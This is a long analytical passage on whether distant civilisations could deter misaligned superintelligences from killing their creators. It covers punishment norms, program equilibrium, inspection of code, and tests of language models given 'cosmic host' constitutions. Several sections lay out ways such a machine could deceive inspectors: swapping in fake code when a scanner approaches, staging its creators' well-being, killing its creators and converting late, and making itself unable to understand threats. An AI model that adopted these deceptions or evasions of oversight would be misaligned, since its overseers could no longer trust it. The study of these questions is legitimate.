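Scientific American's *Punishing Cheaters Promotes the Evolution of Cooperation* describes a 2010 model by Robert Boyd, Herbert Gintis and Samuel Bowles in which cooperation survives because group members punish cheaters collectively. Civilisations would find it much harder to join forces before punishing a cheater. A call for help to a neighbour 150 million light years away takes 150 million years to arrive, and ships travelling at nine-tenths of the speed of light need another 167 million years to reach the caller.

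Each civilisation would also rather leave it to others to commit. Suppose ten aligned civilisations each decide whether to commit. A civilisation that commits gives up 1 unit of value, and each of the ten, including itself, gains 0.3 units because the commitment restrains machines that might otherwise take over their surroundings. If all ten commit, each gains 3 units and gives up 1, for a net gain of 2. A civilisation that relies on the other nine gains 2.7 and gives up nothing. Each does better by staying out, whatever the others do, but if all ten stay out, none gains anything.

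Henrich and Boyd (2001) describe the same problem in human societies, where cooperators who don't punish can free-ride on those who do. Evidential cooperation, which Treutlein models, solves the problem only if the civilisations' decisions are correlated. In this example, a civilisation's commitment would have to make each of the others at least 26 percentage points more likely to commit.

Punishing becomes less of a burden if deterrence works. Boyd, Gintis and colleagues (2003), in *The evolution of altruistic punishment*, point out that helping uses up resources however many cheats there are, while punishing does so only when somebody cheats. Once cheating is rare, punishers do almost as well as cooperators who never punish. Likewise, if nearly all machines spared their creators, a punisher would have few wars to fight. The first punishers have no such advantage, and later ones won't have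 it either if the threat usually fails.

### Punishing those who don't punish

The second clause of MSRayne's promise addresses free-riding directly, because it makes aligned civilisations that knowingly stay out liable to punishment too.

The political scientist Robert Axelrod called such a rule a metanorm in "An Evolutionary Approach to Norms" (1986). He treated norms as a matter of degree, with a norm existing to the extent that most people behave as expected and others often punish those they see doing otherwise (definition reproduced in lecture slides by Mintz-Woo, 2010).

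Axelrod's simulation had twenty agents, each with four opportunities to break a norm. An agent that broke it gained 3 points, and each of the others lost 1. At each opportunity, the agent knew the probability S that any given agent would see the offence. The bolder an agent was, the higher S could be before it held back. An agent's vengefulness was the probability that it punished an offence it saw. Punishing took 2 points from the punisher and 9 from the offender. More successful agents left more offspring, with occasional random mutations. Axelrod ran the simulation five times, for 100 generations each.

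A norm deters better when more agents enforce it. If one other agent punishes every offence it sees, breaking the norm is worthwhile whenever S, the chance that any given agent sees the offence, is below a third. If all nineteen do, it is worthwhile only when S is below about 1.8 per cent. But an agent gains nothing directly from punishing, so less vengeful agents tend to do better. One of Axelrod's five runs ended with moderate vengefulness and hardly any boldness, and two ended with little of either. In the other two, agents broke the norm freely and almost nobody punished them.

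He then let agents punish anyone who saw an offence and ignored it. As before, the punisher lost 2 and the punished agent lost 9. All five runs now ended with an established norm. An agent that ignores an offence saves 2 but risks losing 9 to each of eighteen others. If agents see half of what the others do, an agent can expect to lose as much by ignoring an offence as by punishing it when average vengefulness is 2.5 per cent.

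Later reimplementations of Axelrod's model give his results mixed support. Matthews (2015), in *Evolution of Norms*, found that the version without metanorms rarely collapsed into universal offending, and that metanorms made convergence on high vengefulness faster and more predictable. *The evolution of metanorms* broadly confirmed Axelrod's results, although metanorms failed between groups of unequal power unless the agents had a more elaborate system of sanctions. Another reimplementation produced the opposite results when the model ran for longer or its parameters were changed slightly.

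Civilisations would normally be unequal in power, since they differ in age by millions of years. They also can't learn as Axelrod's agents do, with successful strategies spreading over many generations. A civilisation makes its commitment once, perhaps before it has observed anyone else. Axelrod's simulation is therefore better evidence that a metanorm can preserve a rule than that separate civilisations would arrive at one.

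MSRayne's wording avoids the familiar infinite regress in which somebody must punish those who don't punish, somebody else must punish those who neglect that duty, and so on. MSRayne requires other civilisations to make "the same promise", which includes the second clause, so a civilisation that promised to fight misaligned machines but to forgive non-members would itself be liable to punishment.

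The clause also gives a civilisation that would prefer not to join a reason to avoid listening for messages, because it applies only to creators who knew of the promise. The wording is unclear about whether a civilisation that worked out the rule for itself counts as having known.

### A rule hostile to creators

A metanorm can preserve bad rules as well as good ones. In *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, Boyd and Richerson (1992) analysed moralistic strategies, whose followers cooperate, punish those who don't, and punish those who fail to punish. If the punishment is severe enough, such a strategy is stable once it is common, because anyone who departs from it does worse. Boyd and Richerson showed that the same kind of punishment can stabilise any behaviour that would otherwise put the individual at a disadvantage, even if nobody benefits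 from it.

Superintelligences could therefore sustain the opposite rule, under which each destroys its creators and attacks any superintelligence that spares its own or refuses to join such an attack. Misaligned machines might favour this rule because surviving creators can build rivals. A machine that expected the others around it to enforce the rule would be safer if it killed its creators, even if none of the others gained from the killing.

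The two rules partly cancel each other out. If 30 per cent of the punishers a machine might meet would attack it for killing its creators and 20 per cent would attack it for sparing them, killing them raises its chance of being attacked by only 10 percentage points.

Boyd and Richerson's result doesn't imply that the two rules are equally likely to become common. Biological civilisations write the first commitments, and few would ask other machines to kill their creators. The hostile rule would have to come mainly from misaligned machines, which might also threaten punishers in return. But if most civilisations fail at alignment, misaligned machines will outnumber aligned ones, and they will share an interest in being left alone despite their different goals.

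### Civilisations that can't make the promise

A commenter on MSRayne's post objected that some aligned civilisations couldn't have joined even if they had wanted to. One might have known only one workable alignment method, such as a recursive design in which each AI learns to imitate a human who can consult the previous version. Its engineers might not have known how to add a commitment to punish. Another might have lived on a planet with strong gravity, beside a star that drowned out its radio signals, and had no way to announce anything.

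MSRayne replied that a reasonable attempt should be enough, even if it fails. The commenter asked whether this still applied if the attempt had almost no chance of working and a good chance of making the AI misaligned. The rule can therefore work against itself. If adding the commitment lowers a civilisation's chance of alignment from 50 to 45 per cent, then about five more of every hundred civilisations that try will create misaligned machines. The commitments have to save more creators than that to do more good than harm.

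A civilisation could honestly decide that the attempt was too dangerous, and someone examining its records a hundred million years later would struggle to tell that decision from free-riding. If danger is accepted as an excuse, every reluctant civilisation can claim it, but rejecting it means attacking people for having been careful with their own AI.

The same commenter doubted, as critics of the 2025 broadcast proposal did, that a signal from Earth would reach a civilisation that had not yet built a superintelligence. MSRayne agreed and eventually called the proposal "a really horrible idea".

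### Focal points

If civilisations can't exchange messages, they have to settle on a rule separately. Thomas Schelling studied a simpler version of this problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if the two couldn't communicate. A majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. When people had to name heads or tails and would win only if their partner named the same side, 36 out of 42 said heads. Two people with those tendencies would match about 76 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if they guessed at random. Game theorists call such prominent answers focal points, or Schelling points.

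"Spare your creators" has some of the qualities of a focal point. It can apply to almost any superintelligence, since nearly all have creators, and it names no species or planet. It also has a natural threshold. "Give your creators a tenth of everything" lacks one, because it is unclear why the share should be a tenth rather than a twentieth, and a tenth may seem a round number only to beings that count in tens.

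But other rules are about as simple. Superintelligences might settle on leaving every inhabited system alone, as 9-tsiak does in Alexander's story, or on deferring to whoever is oldest. Schelling's respondents knew the same city and the same coins, while alien civilisations may share only mathematics, physics and the experience of building an AI.

If punishers divided evenly among five rules and only one protected creators, the chance of meeting a relevant punisher would fall by four-fifths. In the earlier example with equal ages, the most that a machine could give up to comply would drop from 2.5 to 0.5 per cent. The reduction is smaller if the rules overlap. A machine that exterminates its creators also breaks a rule against disturbing inhabited systems, so punishers can choose different rules as long as they all forbid this act.

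### Acausal normalcy

Andrew Critch, a mathematician and AI researcher, argues in *Acausal normalcy* (2023) that working out bargains with one distant civilisation at a time is inefficient. He thinks it would be better to ask what civilisations in general would agree to, which he regards as close to what moral philosophers already do.

The reasoning looks circular, because each civilisation supports a norm only if it expects the others to support it for the same reason. Critch answers with Payor's lemma, a short theorem about provability. Let x be the statement that everyone upholds a certain norm, and let □x mean that x is provable. The lemma assumes that everyone will uphold the norm if they can prove that its being provable would be enough to make it true. The proof takes six lines:

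1. x → (□x → x). This is true of any statement x.
2. □x → □(□x → x). If x is provable, so is anything that follows from it by line 1.
3. □(□x → x) → x. This is the assumption.
4. □x → x. This follows from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□x → x). Line 4 is now proved, so it is provable.
6. x. This follows from lines 3 and 5.

The proof avoids the regress of mutual simulation, but the agents have to know that line 3 is true of everyone involved, which is hard to know about civilisations nobody has observed. The lemma also works for any x, so, like Boyd and Richerson's punishment, it could support a rule that creators must die as easily as a rule that protects them.

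Critch expects widely acceptable norms to include respect for boundaries, such as cell membranes, skin, fences and national borders. Respecting a boundary means crossing it only with the consent of whoever is on the other side. A cosmic version of this norm would require aliens to get humanity's consent before visiting Earth. He also expects civilisations to reject any norm against their own existence, since most species that exist want to go on existing.

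A machine that kills its creators violates their boundaries about as thoroughly as possible. But a rule against crossing boundaries might also forbid a punisher from invading the machine's territory, unless the rule made an exception for enforcement. Critch himself doesn't expect AI systems to discover and obey such norms automatically, and he says the norms don't solve the problem of AI safety.

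One reader of *Acausal normalcy* objected that the weak gain a lot from a norm of mutual restraint, while an agent that knew it was the strongest would gain little. Uncertainty about their own rank gives even strong agents some reason to cooperate, but the reader saw no reason why this should exactly offset their advantage, and suspected that the preferences of the powerful would count for more.

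### The cosmic host

An older and more powerful society of superintelligences might already have settled the question. In the draft manuscript *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) uses "cosmic host" to mean the entity or entities whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. The host might consist of advanced civilisations, superintelligences, the operators of a simulation or a god. Bostrom thinks a host probably exists, because the universe may be infinite and humans may be living in a simulation.

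The host could influence places it doesn't control by doing things in its own region that matter to agents elsewhere, and basing those actions on its predictions of how those agents behave. Its members might also come to share norms, either because advanced societies develop in similar ways or because the members meet or predict one another's choices.

Bostrom argues that humans would have prudential and moral reasons to respect such norms. The prudential reason is that how humanity fares may depend on whether it obeys them. To explain the moral reason, he compares humanity to a passenger in a shared sleeping compartment whose companions have all asked for the window to stay open. The passenger should respect their wishes, even if strong enough to close the window by force. Bostrom therefore recommends building superintelligence that would be a good cosmic citizen, one that cooperates and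 is willing to leave room for others.

The prudential argument also applies to a misaligned superintelligence. Bostrom expects superintelligences to follow cosmic norms when they have prudential reasons to, but says that following them for moral reasons may require moral motives. A paperclip maximiser would therefore spare its creators only if the norms demanded it and breaking them would mean fewer paperclips.

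The draft doesn't claim that the norms protect creators, and one of its appendices describes a host that might want alignment to fail. If most of the host's members are misaligned AIs that share a goal, they may welcome another AI with the same goal, even if it wants unlimited resources. If misaligned AIs instead have different goals that compete for unlimited resources, the host may prefer that civilisations solve alignment. Human values seem easier to accommodate, since most people would rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1 per cent chance of a hundred.

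### The 2026 critique

*What can we say about the cosmic host*, posted in March 2026, sets out five assumptions behind Bostrom's argument, each of which depends on the ones before it:

1. Rationality is a useful basis for thinking about alien civilisations and superintelligences.
2. At least some of these can coordinate on a large scale.
3. They have stable preferences about the cosmos.
4. Some of those preferences give others a moral or prudential reason to comply.
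5. A superintelligence can discover what the preferences are.

Moderate doubt about each of the five assumptions makes it unlikely that all of them are true. If each has an 80 per cent chance of being true given the earlier ones, the chance that all five are true is about 33 per cent. At 60 per cent each, it is about 8 per cent.

The author describes three ways in which norms might form. Civilisations that meet can negotiate and observe each other, though delays may make each encounter effectively a one-off. Civilisations can also influence regions they don't govern, which favours simple policies settled in advance. Those that never meet can only choose policies they expect to correlate with those of others. The author considers this third way the most speculative, because very different minds may not reason alike. The deterrence argument depends on it most, since punishers must adopt their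 rule before they meet.

The critique also distinguishes norms from domination. A rule that holds only because a stronger party can easily impose it is domination, whereas a norm persists because several parties expect one another to comply. MSRayne's promise would become a norm in this sense only if punishers of comparable strength held one another to it.

Many advanced civilisations might take no part in punishment, so there could be fewer punishers than advanced civilisations. Some may have stopped expanding, some may hide, and others may remain dormant for billions of years until the universe is cold enough for more efficient computing.

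The author tentatively lists some principles that cooperative civilisations might share, including caution about irreversibly destroying anything of value, which would count against exterminating one's creators. More speculatively, the author suggests that humans might have some bargaining power as the builders of a superintelligence, which could preserve them while giving up almost nothing. Like the earlier argument from correlation with similar machines, this works only if the machine cares what happens elsewhere and remains uncertain enough for its own conduct to count as evidence.

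### Tests on language models

The same author followed the critique with *ECL-pilled models write constitutions for ASI*, which reports an experiment on whether written instructions could make existing language models favour the preferences of a cosmic host. The experiment did not test whether the models would spare their creators or punish anyone.

The author started from a 37-clause constitution, a statement of principles for an AI to follow. Six AI-simulated delegates proposed amendments to every clause. According to the project page, *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament*, five represented ethical traditions such as Kantianism and virtue ethics, and the sixth spoke for acausal coordination. A language model combined the amendments into two versions, one based on a 10 per cent chance that the cosmic host exists and the other on a 90 per cent chance. A separate "policy-only" document left out aliens,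 simulations and human welfare, but kept the idea of choosing the policy that would be best if similar agents adopted it.

The models then faced 30 invented dilemmas based on science fiction, fantasy and indigenous myths. In each one, they chose between answers that prioritised human welfare, reducing suffering or following cosmic norms. The table shows by how many percentage points the share of cosmic answers rose compared with a test without any document.

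| Model | 90% document | Policy-only document |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | +17 | +25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +12 | +26 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct | +7 | +20 |

For Gemini 3 Pro, the 90 per cent document raised the share from 18 to 35 per cent, and the 10 per cent version lowered it by 15 points. The 90 per cent document had less effect on Anthropic's models, raising the share by 3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4 points for Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5's human-welfare answers fell by 18 points, but it switched mainly to reducing suffering. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 chose cosmic answers less often than before.

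The author takes the policy-only results as a sign that Gemini responds to the decision theory and not just to talk of aliens. But the policy-only document also lacked the 90 per cent version's strict priority for preventing suffering, which had steered several models away from cosmic answers in at least one dilemma. On separate questions resembling Newcomb's problem, the 90 per cent document moved Gemini 3 Pro towards evidential decision theory by 29 points, Opus 4.5 by 12 and GPT-5.1 by 6. OLMo Instruct moved towards causal decision theory, so its larger number of cosmic answers may not reflect acausal reasoning.

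Most of the tests used three runs, or 90 answers per condition, so a change of 3 points is about three answers. Language models wrote both the dilemmas and the constitutions. The author warns that the models may have been matching patterns, and suggests repeating the test with a scrambled document of similar length. In one panel discussion, Gemini 3 Pro insisted that the 10 per cent constitution expressed 90 per cent confidence, and said the other models were hallucinating when they quoted the text.

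Newer models can agree far more closely about decision theory. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL*, a 2026 research note, reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each preferred functional decision theory in 100 out of 100 trials. Both learned from human writing, presumably much of it the same, so their agreement is weak evidence of what an alien machine would conclude. Training can also change this preference. After reinforcement learning on prisoner's dilemmas against a copy of itself, Kimi K2.6 was 3.4 times as likely to call causal decision theory correct.

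## How compliance could be checked

Even if many civilisations settled on the same rule, each punisher would still have to find out whether the machine it met had followed that rule. Under MSRayne's promise, the punisher needs to know what the machine values, what its creators valued, what it did to them, and whether it now holds the required commitment. A punisher that checks only whether the creators survived can ignore the machine's goals, but it still has to learn about the machine's past.

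The machine's code might reveal its present goals and commitments, but it is a poor guide to what its dead creators wanted. A machine that can rewrite itself can also delete its record of killing them.

Testing errors weaken the deterrent. If a punisher attacks every machine that fails its test and no others, s in the compliance inequality is the share of betrayers that fail minus the share of compliant machines that fail. For example, if 80 per cent of betrayers and 30 per cent of compliant machines fail, s is 0.5, the value used in the earlier examples.

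### Programs that read each other's code

Game theorists have studied an ideal case in which the players are computer programs that read each other's source code before they move. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, proposed a very short program for the prisoner's dilemma:

```
IF the other program is identical to this one
THEN cooperate
ELSE defect
```

With the payoffs used earlier, two players who both submit this program get 3 each. If one submits anything else, the other defects and the first gets at most 1, so neither gains by switching. Tennenholtz calls this a program equilibrium. He also proved that longer programs of this kind can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could secure if all the others tried to minimize its payoff. If one player submits a different program, all the others punish it.

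These results assume that the players agree on a programming language, that every program eventually stops, and that a computer runs exactly the programs the players submitted. The equilibrium is also fragile because, as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out, the program defects against a version of itself that differs only by a comment in the code. Two civilisations that had never met would not write identical superintelligences, so punishers that tested for identical code would fight each other.

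### Proofs about the other program

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) replaced the comparison of texts with reasoning about behaviour. Its FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots cooperate with each other even though each one's choice depends on the other's. This follows from Löb's theorem, which holds that if a formal system can prove that a particular statement is true if it is provable, the system can prove the statement itself.

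Let A mean that one FairBot cooperates and B that the other does. As before, □ means "it is provable that".

1. □A → B, and □B → A. This is how the programs work.
2. □(A and B) → (A and B). This follows from line 1.
3. A and B. This follows from line 2 by Löb's theorem.

FairBots cooperate even if their authors used different programming languages, and no program can exploit them as long as the formal system proves only truths. But the same three-line argument gives a bad result for programs that cooperate unless they can prove that the other will defect. If A and B now stand for defection, it follows that both programs defect. In this idealised setting, two punishers that trusted strangers until they found proof against them would end up fighting.

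FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everybody. Barasz and colleagues' PrudentBot avoids this by requiring a second proof, that the other program would defect against one that always defects. MSRayne's promise contains a similar test, since it depends on how a civilisation would treat a betrayer.

The paper doesn't conclude that rational agents will cooperate in practice. Its set-up assumes a perfectly reliable exchange of source code, and the proofs might take impossibly long to find. A limited version of FairBot that searches only for proofs up to a certain length still cooperates with its own kind if that length is great enough. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) formalises the theory of such limited programs in Lean 4, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, and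 extends it to programs that receive only partial information about each other. It treats the cooperation as a possible danger, because AI agents might use it to collude against the protocols meant to keep them aligned.

### Running the other program

A large neural network may be too opaque for anyone to prove much about what it will do. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that simulates its opponent instead. With a small probability ε, the program cooperates immediately. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. If two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually one of them cooperates without simulating, and each program in the chain then copies that move. If ε is 5 per cent, the chain contains 19 simulations on average. Against an opponent that always defects, the program loses only a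 little, with an expected payoff of 0.95 instead of the 1 it would get by always defecting too.

The method is harder to apply with more than two players. A program that simulates two opponents starts 1.9 further simulations on average, so the number of simulations grows at each level instead of shrinking. The program could simulate one opponent chosen at random, but *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) shows why this isn't always enough.

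In one three-player example, players 2 and 3 can each either give everyone 3 points or take 8 for themselves. Player 1 can leave them alone or move 3 points from one of them to the other. If everyone cooperates, each gets 6. If player 2 takes the 8 while player 3 cooperates, she gets 11, or 8 if player 1 penalises her. Cheating is unprofitable for her only if player 1 penalises her and player 3 also stops cooperating, which leaves her with 5. Player 1 may therefore simulate player 3, see a defection, and be unable to tell whether player 3 defected first or was punishing player 2. A punisher that came upon two superintelligences at war could likewise be unable to tell which was the aggressor.

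Cooper and colleagues solve the problem with a random sequence that all the programs can read. The sequence assigns each simulation a place in an imagined series of rounds, so a program can replay the earlier rounds in order and find which program defected first. They prove that without a shared sequence, simulation cannot sustain every outcome that Tennenholtz's programs can, although it still produces cooperation in this example.

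A punisher might prefer to check for a general property. *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, a forum post, tries the property of being "nice", which means not attempting to exploit an opponent that one expects to cooperate. Rice's theorem is an obstacle to any such test, because it implies that no procedure can decide for every possible program whether its behaviour has a given property. Cooper and colleagues face this obstacle when testing whether a program's move depends on private random numbers, so they check instead whether the program reads those numbers at all. Alignment with a program's creators is much harder to check, so a punisher would need a simpler sign to look for too.

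Reading an unfamiliar program is difficult in practice too. In a 2013 tournament described in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), programs received each other's source code, but their analysis of it was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored it. Superintelligences would be far better at reading code, but the code would also be far more complicated.

### Whether the code is real

All these programs receive their opponents' true code, or at least true information about it. A commenter on MSRayne's post objected that a machine might run one program on its main computers and switch to another whenever an alien scanner approached. MSRayne asked whether superrationality didn't depend on agents' ability to inspect each other. The commenter answered that physicists study frictionless spheres while knowing that friction exists, and that nobody yet had a good theory of agents with limited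 evidence about each other's code. Duclaux and colleagues' work on partial information begins to fill this gap, but forged code is a bigger problem than incomplete code.

In the prisoner's dilemma used here, cooperation can survive even if programs sometimes manage to fake their code. If a forgery succeeds with probability g, and a failed one leads both sides to defect, the forger's expected payoff is 5g + 1(1 − g) = 1 + 4g. Honest cooperation brings 3, so forgery is worthwhile only if it works more than half the time. This makes cooperation less fragile than a reader of the forum post *A note on the compatibility of different robust program equilibria* predicted. The reader expected it to collapse easily if programs could sometimes fake their code, or if one side had more computing power. Unequal power is the more serious threat, because an older machine might well deceive a younger punisher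 more than half the time.

Distance also makes compliance harder to check. In the earlier example, the machine is 133 million years old when it meets the punisher, and its territory has a radius of 120 million light years. The punisher can inspect whatever is at the border, but any report from the creators' planet is at least 120 million years old. Even an honest machine at the border might not know what other parts of its civilisation have done since.

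*Why AI cannot yet be trusted*, a forum post about present-day systems, describes another limit. Researchers who look inside an AI can find evidence of a hidden goal, but if they find none, they may have missed it. A punisher that demanded certainty that an AI had no hidden goal would therefore punish many innocent machines.

### Minds built for inspection

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are more optimistic about inspection between superintelligences in the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, they suggest that two AIs might inspect each other's minds for trustworthiness. If that proved too hard, the AIs could redesign themselves to be easier to read, or jointly supervise the construction of a third AI that both trusted to represent their interests. In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, they add that the two could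 hand power to this third AI gradually, so that neither had to risk everything at once.

Their argument concerns bargains between AIs, and they don't think humans could take part. They compare humans to someone buying a used car for $8,000. The car is worth $10,000 if it works and nothing if it doesn't, and the buyer can't tell which. Clever salesmen show such buyers the broken cars and save the working ones for customers who can check. Similarly, a machine may keep its promises only to those who can detect a broken one. This is a problem for a young punisher, because under the cube rule the machine in the example has 64 times the punisher's resources and may know exactly what the punisher can detect.

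If a machine could inspect the mind of every superintelligence it met, it could also find out which ones cared about creators, and stop protecting its own when it met one that didn't. *Why ASI might preserve its progenitors* responds to this objection by arguing that a machine may not dare to take part in mutual inspection. The machine would reveal its abilities, goals and exploitable weaknesses, and what it saw in return might be faked.

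A jointly built AI could reduce that danger by examining both sides in private and reporting only whether each had passed. But both sides would have to understand its design well enough to trust it, and a much weaker punisher might be no more able to do that than humans are. Timing also limits the objection, because the machine has nobody to inspect when it first decides whether to kill its creators, so it can only stop protecting them later.

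### Living creators as evidence

The same post argues that a machine's living creators are better evidence of compliance than a mind opened to inspection. Others could in principle observe the creators from outside, and keeping them alive and flourishing would show restraint, long-term planning and tolerance of weaker beings without exposing how the machine worked.

If a punisher demands only that the creators survive, it can check compliance by seeing whether they are alive. Their survival is less useful as evidence of anything else. Barasz and colleagues describe JustBot, a program that cooperates with any program that cooperates with FairBot. A program that cooperates only with FairBot can exploit it. Similarly, a machine could treat its creators well because inspectors look at them, and betray everyone else.

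Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that AIs would draw conclusions about another AI from how it treated humans. Someone who sees a farmer take eggs from his hens doesn't infer that the farmer steals from his neighbours. This undermines the idea that a machine would ruin its reputation among AIs in general by killing its creators, but not the threat from a punisher that cares about the creators themselves.

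The post on preserving progenitors accepts that sparing its creators may take too little of a machine's resources to prove much, just as a small donation from a rich philanthropist reveals little about their character. Suppose a fifth of machines are trustworthy and all of those spare their creators. If only a tenth of the others do so, a machine with living creators has a 71 per cent chance of being trustworthy. If nine-tenths of the others do so, the chance is 22 per cent, barely above the initial 20 per cent. The better the threat works, the less living creators reveal about a machine's character. Giving its creators a tenth of everything would be stronger evidence, because a threat would seldom be strong enough to make an untrustworthy machine do the same.

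### Staged and coerced well-being

A friend of the post's author asked what would happen if humans were "nerve-stapled to smile for the cameras". A machine might kill its creators and fake evidence of their well-being if faking it were easy and others could not check. Other superintelligences would expect this and stop asking for evidence, which would remove the reason to spare anyone. The author has no strong answer, but says an honest machine would want to make its conduct easy to verify, perhaps by welcoming observers or building durable records.

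Complete fabrication would save the machine hardly any resources. Its main advantage would be safety from the creators, but the machine could get most of that safety by keeping them alive under guard, so coercion is the more likely problem.

Interviewing the creators would not settle whether the machine had complied. After 133 million years, more than four million generations would have grown up under its rule, assuming thirty years per generation. The creators' descendants might sincerely praise the machine because it had controlled everything they learned and perhaps how they evolved. A punisher could take some of them out of the machine's territory and see whether they changed their minds, but they would still start with the history the machine had taught them.

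Surprise inspections are impossible over such distances. A ship that leaves the border at nine-tenths of the speed of light takes 133 million years to reach the creators' planet. The light from its departure arrives 13 million years before the ship, so those being inspected have time to prepare.

### Late conversion

A machine might also kill its creators, keep a record of their biology and culture, turn everything into paperclips, and rebuild its creators when a punisher appeared. Or it could rewrite its own goals at that point and sincerely adopt its dead creators' values. Its code would then pass inspection because it would have no misaligned goals left to hide.

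The machine would probably have time. In the example, its outermost colonies first see the punisher's expansion a little under two million years before the two sides meet. The news reaches the creators' home planet in year 250 million, and the punisher's ships can't get there before year 267 million.

Late conversion is attractive because the machine makes the sacrifice only if a punisher turns up. If compliance costs a share c of its value and the chance of a meeting is q, complying from the start costs c, while converting late costs only q × c as long as nobody finds out. If the punisher detects the deception with probability d and attacks, the expected cost of converting late is

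q × (c + d × w × L).

Complying from the start is better only if d exceeds c(1 − q) / (q × w × L). The table shows this threshold when q is 0.1 and a defeated machine loses everything.

| Cost of complying from the start | Detection needed, equal ages | Detection needed, machine three times as old |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 0.4% | 5% |
| 0.2% | 3.6% | 50% |
| 1% | 18% | Even certain detection is not enough |

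If complying meant giving up only one star, almost any chance of detection would be enough to make a machine comply. But if leaving its creators alive carried a 0.2 per cent risk of ruining its plans, an old machine would kill them and rebuild them later unless it expected to be caught at least half the time.

A rule that accepts late conversion does not protect the creators alive at the takeover. At most, it can cause something resembling their species to exist again a hundred million years after their deaths.

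### Rules that depend on history

To remove this option, a punisher has to require that the creators survived without interruption, and not accept later reform as an excuse. It then needs evidence of what happened long before it arrived. Graves, genetic differences between populations and written archives could show that a species had a continuous history, but the machine could forge any evidence inside its territory.

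The machine cannot control light that has already left. Light from the takeover reaches every other civilisation before the machine's ships do, because no ship can overtake it. When the two sides in the example meet, light from year 0 has travelled 13 million light years into the punisher's territory. From the border, the creators' planet appears as it was in year 13 million. With telescopes at different distances between the border and the farthest point that light has reached, the punisher could watch any part of the planet's first 13 million years under the machine.

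A telescope array would need to be roughly 60 million kilometres across to distinguish an Earth-sized planet as a single dot in visible light from 133 million light years away, and much wider to show life on the surface. The machine could also hide the planet, such as by surrounding the star with solar collectors. If a punisher treated every hidden planet as a betrayal, it would attack machines that had hidden their creators for safety, unless those machines had foreseen the rule. Even if the planet remained visible, the machine might be keeping its creators imprisoned there.

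If the punisher never forgives, a machine that has already killed its creators also has no reason to rebuild them or share anything with their successors. The punisher may then have to go to war against a machine that is now sincerely benevolent, endangering the rebuilt species that the machine protects.

The punisher could instead accept late converts but demand more from them. If a machine would lose 0.2 per cent of its value by complying from the start and has a one-in-ten chance of meeting a punisher, early compliance is the better choice only when late converts lose at least 2 per cent. Even a machine three times as old as the punisher might accept that loss, since refusing would mean a war with a 3.6 per cent chance of losing everything. But the punisher can demand more only if it knows that the machine converted late, so it still needs evidence of the machine's history.

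## Threats that are refused or answered in kind

A misaligned superintelligence can make commitments too. It could resolve never to give in to threats, or it could threaten the punisher in return.

### The threat game

The possibilities are easiest to see in a game with one misaligned machine and one punisher.

| What happens | Machine's payoff | Punisher's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The machine complies | 9 | 1 |
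| The machine refuses and the punisher does nothing | 10 | 0 |
| The machine refuses and the punisher punishes it | 2 | −5 |

Suppose neither side has committed to anything. If the machine refuses, the punisher gets −5 for punishing it and 0 for doing nothing, so it does nothing. The machine foresees this and refuses, so it gets 10 and the punisher gets 0.

If the punisher has committed to punish and the machine knows it, the machine gets 2 by refusing and 9 by complying, so it complies and the punisher gets 1.

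If the machine has instead committed to refuse whatever happens, and the punisher knows it, committing to punish would leave the punisher with −5 without changing the machine's choice. The punisher therefore doesn't commit, and the payoffs are again 10 and 0. If each side commits without knowing that the other has, the machine gets 2 and the punisher gets −5, the worst result for both.

In practice, each side faces a whole population, and stubbornness benefits either side only if stubborn opponents are rare. Suppose that a share u of punishers punish every refusal, and that the rest commit to punishment only if they expect machines to give in. A machine with a policy of refusing then expects 10 − 8u, while a policy of complying brings 9, so refusing is better if u is below one in eight. If a share r of machines always refuse and the others give in to threats, committing brings a punisher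 (1 − r) − 5r = 1 − 6r, which is worthwhile only if r is below one in six.

A punisher could save resources by punishing only some refusals, chosen at random. A chance of punishment just above one in eight is enough to make a machine comply if it takes the threat as given. The punisher then loses only about 0.6 per refusal on average, so committing is still worthwhile even if 60 per cent of machines refuse regardless. But less frequent punishment also makes a policy of refusing safer for machines. If even a few punishers would give up when faced with that policy, machines do better by adopting it.

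### Ignoring threats before they arrive

In 2010, a LessWrong user raised a problem with Rolf Nelson's scheme for deterring a rogue AI, which relies on simulating it. The user argued that the AI has an incentive to rewrite itself, before it first looks at the outside world, so that it can't understand such threats. The AI would then in effect have moved first, because anyone who simulates it to see how it would respond will discover this before threatening it and see that a threat is useless. The user thought the argument sounded neat but had no idea whether it was correct.

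One reply was that the people making the threat might intend to carry it out whether or not the AI could understand it. An AI that foresaw this might choose to remain able to understand it. Another reader expressed the choice as an inequality, in which b is the AI's chance of success if it converts Earth into computing material, g is its chance if it leaves Earth alone, and n is the probability it gives to not being in a simulation. If a simulated AI that ignores the threat always fails, making itself unable to understand the threat is worthwhile only if b × n > g. With b at 99 per cent and g at 95 per cent, the AI has to be about 96 per cent sure that it isn't in a simulation.

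A machine that learned from human writing has probably read about such threats long before it can rewrite itself to be unable to understand them. The plan could still work, because the machine can know the argument without knowing whether any punisher has acted on it. The more serious drawback is that a machine that can't understand threats also can't avoid the punishers that will attack whether or not it understands them.

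### The argument for ignoring blackmail

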